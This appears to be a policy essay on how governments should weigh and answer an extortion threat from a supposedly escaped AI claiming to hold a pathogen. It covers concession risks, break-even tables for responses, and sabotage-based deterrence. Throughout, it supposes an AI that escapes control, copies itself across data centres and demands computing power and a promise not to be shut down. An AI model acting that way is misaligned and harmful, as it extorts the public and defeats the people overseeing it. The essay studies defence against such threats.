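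People might find a machine's threat more believable than a person's. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this in survey experiments with British members of parliament and the public about a future Russian invasion of Estonia. In the scenario, Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened, and in some versions a computer would launch them automatically. Schwartz and Horowitz reasoned that a computer would carry out a threat regardless of the cost, so a leader who hands over the decision seems more committed. They found some support for this, though the results were inconsistent across the three samples. But everyone knows that Russia has nuclear weapons. With a rogue AI, the main doubt is whether the weapon exists, and the AI's resolve to use it matters only if it does.

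Finally, the sender may be human. An ordinary extortionist could pose as an AI to seem more capable or to send investigators after the wrong suspect. A hostile state or a business rival could do the same to provoke a government into attacking someone else's computers. Any of them could easily imitate an AI's writing, for example by having an AI write the letter.

Officials should therefore estimate the probability that an AI has escaped separately from the probability that the sender has a pathogen. A 30% chance of an escape would justify a serious effort to find and contain the system, even if officials thought there was only a 0.1% chance that the sender had a pathogen.

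### Paying in computing power

Conceding to the AI's demands creates a countervailing risk. A kidnapper usually leaves after receiving a ransom, but an AI that receives more computing power and a promise not to shut it down becomes harder to control, and might later acquire the weapon it had only claimed to have.

Suppose an AI with a real pathogen would release it half the time if the government refused, but only a tenth of the time if the government conceded. If there is a 0.1% chance that the claim is true, refusing carries a 0.05% risk of an attack. Conceding carries a 0.01% risk, plus the risk that an AI that was bluffing later carries out such an attack because of the resources it received. Conceding is safer only if a bluffing AI has less than about a 0.04% chance of doing this.

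| Probability that the claim is true | Highest chance of a bluffer becoming dangerous at which conceding is still safer |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% |
| 1.1% | 0.44% |
| 50% | 40% |

Conceding is very hard to justify when the AI's claim has a low probability of being true. Few people would bet that an escaped AI willing to threaten mass murder had less than a 1 in 2,500 chance of misusing a large supply of computers. If the claim is probably true, however, a concession might prevent an attack that nothing else could stop. These figures also leave out the other bluffers that a successful demand would attract, and deterring them is the main argument for committing in advance to refuse.

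The government can still talk to the system. Negotiators might learn something from its answers, and a long conversation gives investigators time to trace the system. Negotiators could also offer it computers that the government can monitor and switch off, much as the FBI left a fake ransom in 1975. This would be risky if the pathogen was real and the system discovered the deception.

### The case for acting early

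The best argument for a rapid response is that governments can withdraw soldiers and let flights resume, but they may be unable to contain a contagious pathogen once it has spread to several cities. If infections double every five days, ten cases become 40 in ten days and 640 in a month. Stopping the outbreak might then require a response 64 times as large as at the start.

An AI running in one place today could have copies in many others by next week, so a government that waits for proof may lose its chance to contain the AI as well as the disease.

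Uncertainty about the estimate also favours acting. If officials think the true probability could equally be 0.1% or 5%, they should plan for the average, about 2.6%, rather than settle on the lower figure because it seems more normal. They should be especially wary of relying on past hoaxes, because the people who sent some 350 false nuclear threats did not have AI models that were improving from month to month. Officials also cannot infer from the 2025 laboratory trial what a system of late 2026 or 2027 could do.

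All this supports a low threshold for measures that are cheap or easy to undo. Whether it supports drastic ones depends on their cost. Righetti assumes that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, and that the epidemic would kill 2.5 million people. At 10 million dollars per life, the value used in the earlier examples, a real attack would cause an average loss of 5 trillion dollars. The other figures below are invented. The share of the loss that a response removes allows for the chance that the response provokes the attack.

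| Response | Cost | Share of the loss removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the sender and alerting hospitals and laboratories | $50 million | 5% | 0.02% |
| Cutting off the suspected system | $500 million | 20% | 0.05% |
| Shutting every large data centre in the country for a week | $100 billion | 25% | 8% |
| Bombing a data centre in another country | $500 billion | 20% | 50% |

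The first two responses are worth making even if the threat has only a 0.1% chance of being real, which is below the doctrine's 1% threshold. At 1.1%, they are still the only ones worth making, but a government following the doctrine would treat the threat as certain and see a reason to make all four.

### Shutdowns, strikes and medicines

Shutting down every large data centre would be the broadest way to stop a system whose location nobody knows. It would also stop the work of many of the hospitals, payment systems and researchers that depend on those computers, including some that would be needed in an epidemic. Engineers could restore the power after a week, but patients might die in the meantime. The shutdown could also fail if the system had a copy on smaller machines or in another country.

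A strike on a foreign data centre is worse, since it kills people and might start a war. Someone who wanted to damage a rival country's AI industry could try to provoke such a strike by posing as an AI, writing a threat and leaving clues that point to one of that country's data centres. Curveball needed a story about trailers, several intelligence agencies and a government that already wanted a war. A forger with an AI could produce at least the story, the documents and fake supporting witnesses in an afternoon.

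Neither measure would destroy a pathogen that already exists. If an accomplice has it in a freezer, he can release it after the computers are gone, and the attack on the system may be his signal to do so. Cutting off the system helps only if it is more likely to prevent a release than to cause one. Officials would need to consider how the accomplice receives his instructions and what he would do if they stopped.

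Medical precautions, like the smallpox vaccine, can harm people even if no attack comes. Suppose a preventive drug kills one person in a million, so that giving it to 100 million people would kill about 100. If it would save 100,000 lives on average in a real attack, it would break even if the threat had a 0.1% chance of being real. But that assumes the sender has named the right disease. If only one real sender in ten would do so, the break-even probability rises to 1%. A bluffer could also deliberately name a disease whose treatment has dangerous side effects.

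Here too, waiting for a first confirmed case would avoid most of the harm, provided the drug still worked by then and doctors could distribute it in time.

### Steps that help either way

Several measures are useful if the claim is true, if an AI is bluffing and if the sender is a person:

- **Preserving and tracing the evidence.** Investigators can keep the messages, payment records and computer logs, and look for the people whom the sender has contacted. An extortionist leaves a trail whether or not he is human.
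- **Restricting the suspected system.** Companies can freeze the accounts it seems to be using and limit its access to money and computing power. They can restore the accounts later if they have made a mistake.
- **Checking suppliers.** Companies that make DNA to order can look again at recent purchases and examine new ones more closely. Chan and colleagues call this step a critical control point, because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical thing, though they warn that AI can make dangerous sequences harder for screening software to recognise.
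- **Watching for illness.** Hospitals and public laboratories can look for unusual cases, which would also help them to catch a natural outbreak.
- **Moving supplies.** The government can bring protective equipment, tests and medicines closer to likely targets without giving anyone a drug.

These steps can do harm. Freezing the wrong company's accounts could ruin it, and a public alert might cause panic or encourage imitators. If thousands of officials spent a month on a single message, a bluffer who wanted to waste the government's time would have succeeded. The first response should therefore be small, and grow if investigators find evidence that a bluffer would struggle to fake. They should also look for evidence that would justify reducing the response, such as proof that the supposed accomplice does not exist.

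### Plans for rogue systems and rival projects

Governments would do better to prepare in advance. Generous and colleagues want the American national laboratories to study AI's dangerous capabilities on a large scale and to work more closely with the companies that build it. They also discuss a form of civil defence in which the country would fund medicines and other countermeasures that it could make and distribute quickly. These would also work against a human attacker, and would not require anyone to decide whether a particular threat was real. They acknowledge, however, that governments have always been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialise.

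A more aggressive proposal is to act before a dangerous system escapes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in reply. Under the proposal, a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing its data centres.

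Hendrycks and his co-authors argue partly from the risk of losing control of an AI. If one country hurries and its AI escapes, every other country is in danger, so each has an interest in stopping the project early. The threat of sabotage would give developers a strong reason to be careful. It might also prevent a worse confrontation later, and a cyberattack that spoils a few months of training is much milder than a war. To keep the arrangement stable, they call for clear understandings about how each side would escalate, data centres far from cities, and enough openness for rivals to see what happens inside them.

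The objections resemble those to preventive war in Iraq. A rival must judge how close a secret project is to something dangerous, and in Debs and Monteiro's model, poor information can lead a state to attack without evidence. More openness would help, but the countries that distrust each other most are the least likely to allow it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call watching rival projects and agreeing on thresholds for escalation "wicked" problems, with no neat technical solution. A country that expected sabotage might also hide its computers or spread them out, which would leave other governments knowing even less.

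The deterrent could discourage governments and companies from pursuing a reckless project, but once a system has escaped, threatening its former developer gives the system no reason to stop. By then the developer may be the best source of help, because its engineers know how the system behaves and may be able to recognise its messages. Bombing their offices would make that help harder to get.

Supporters of early sabotage can reply that this is why a government should act before the AI escapes. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and neither country has since used a nuclear weapon in war. That may have been partly luck, and an escaped AI might be harder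 to deter than the Soviet Union or China. But officials in both cases had serious reasons to think waiting was too dangerous, and waiting turned out far better than the wars they were considering.

If the suspected system is in another country, that country's government can usually switch it off with much less risk than a foreign air force can. The government has its own reason to act, since its citizens would also catch the disease. But it would be hard to persuade that the warning is not a trick to disable its computers, and it would need to see the evidence and test it for itself.
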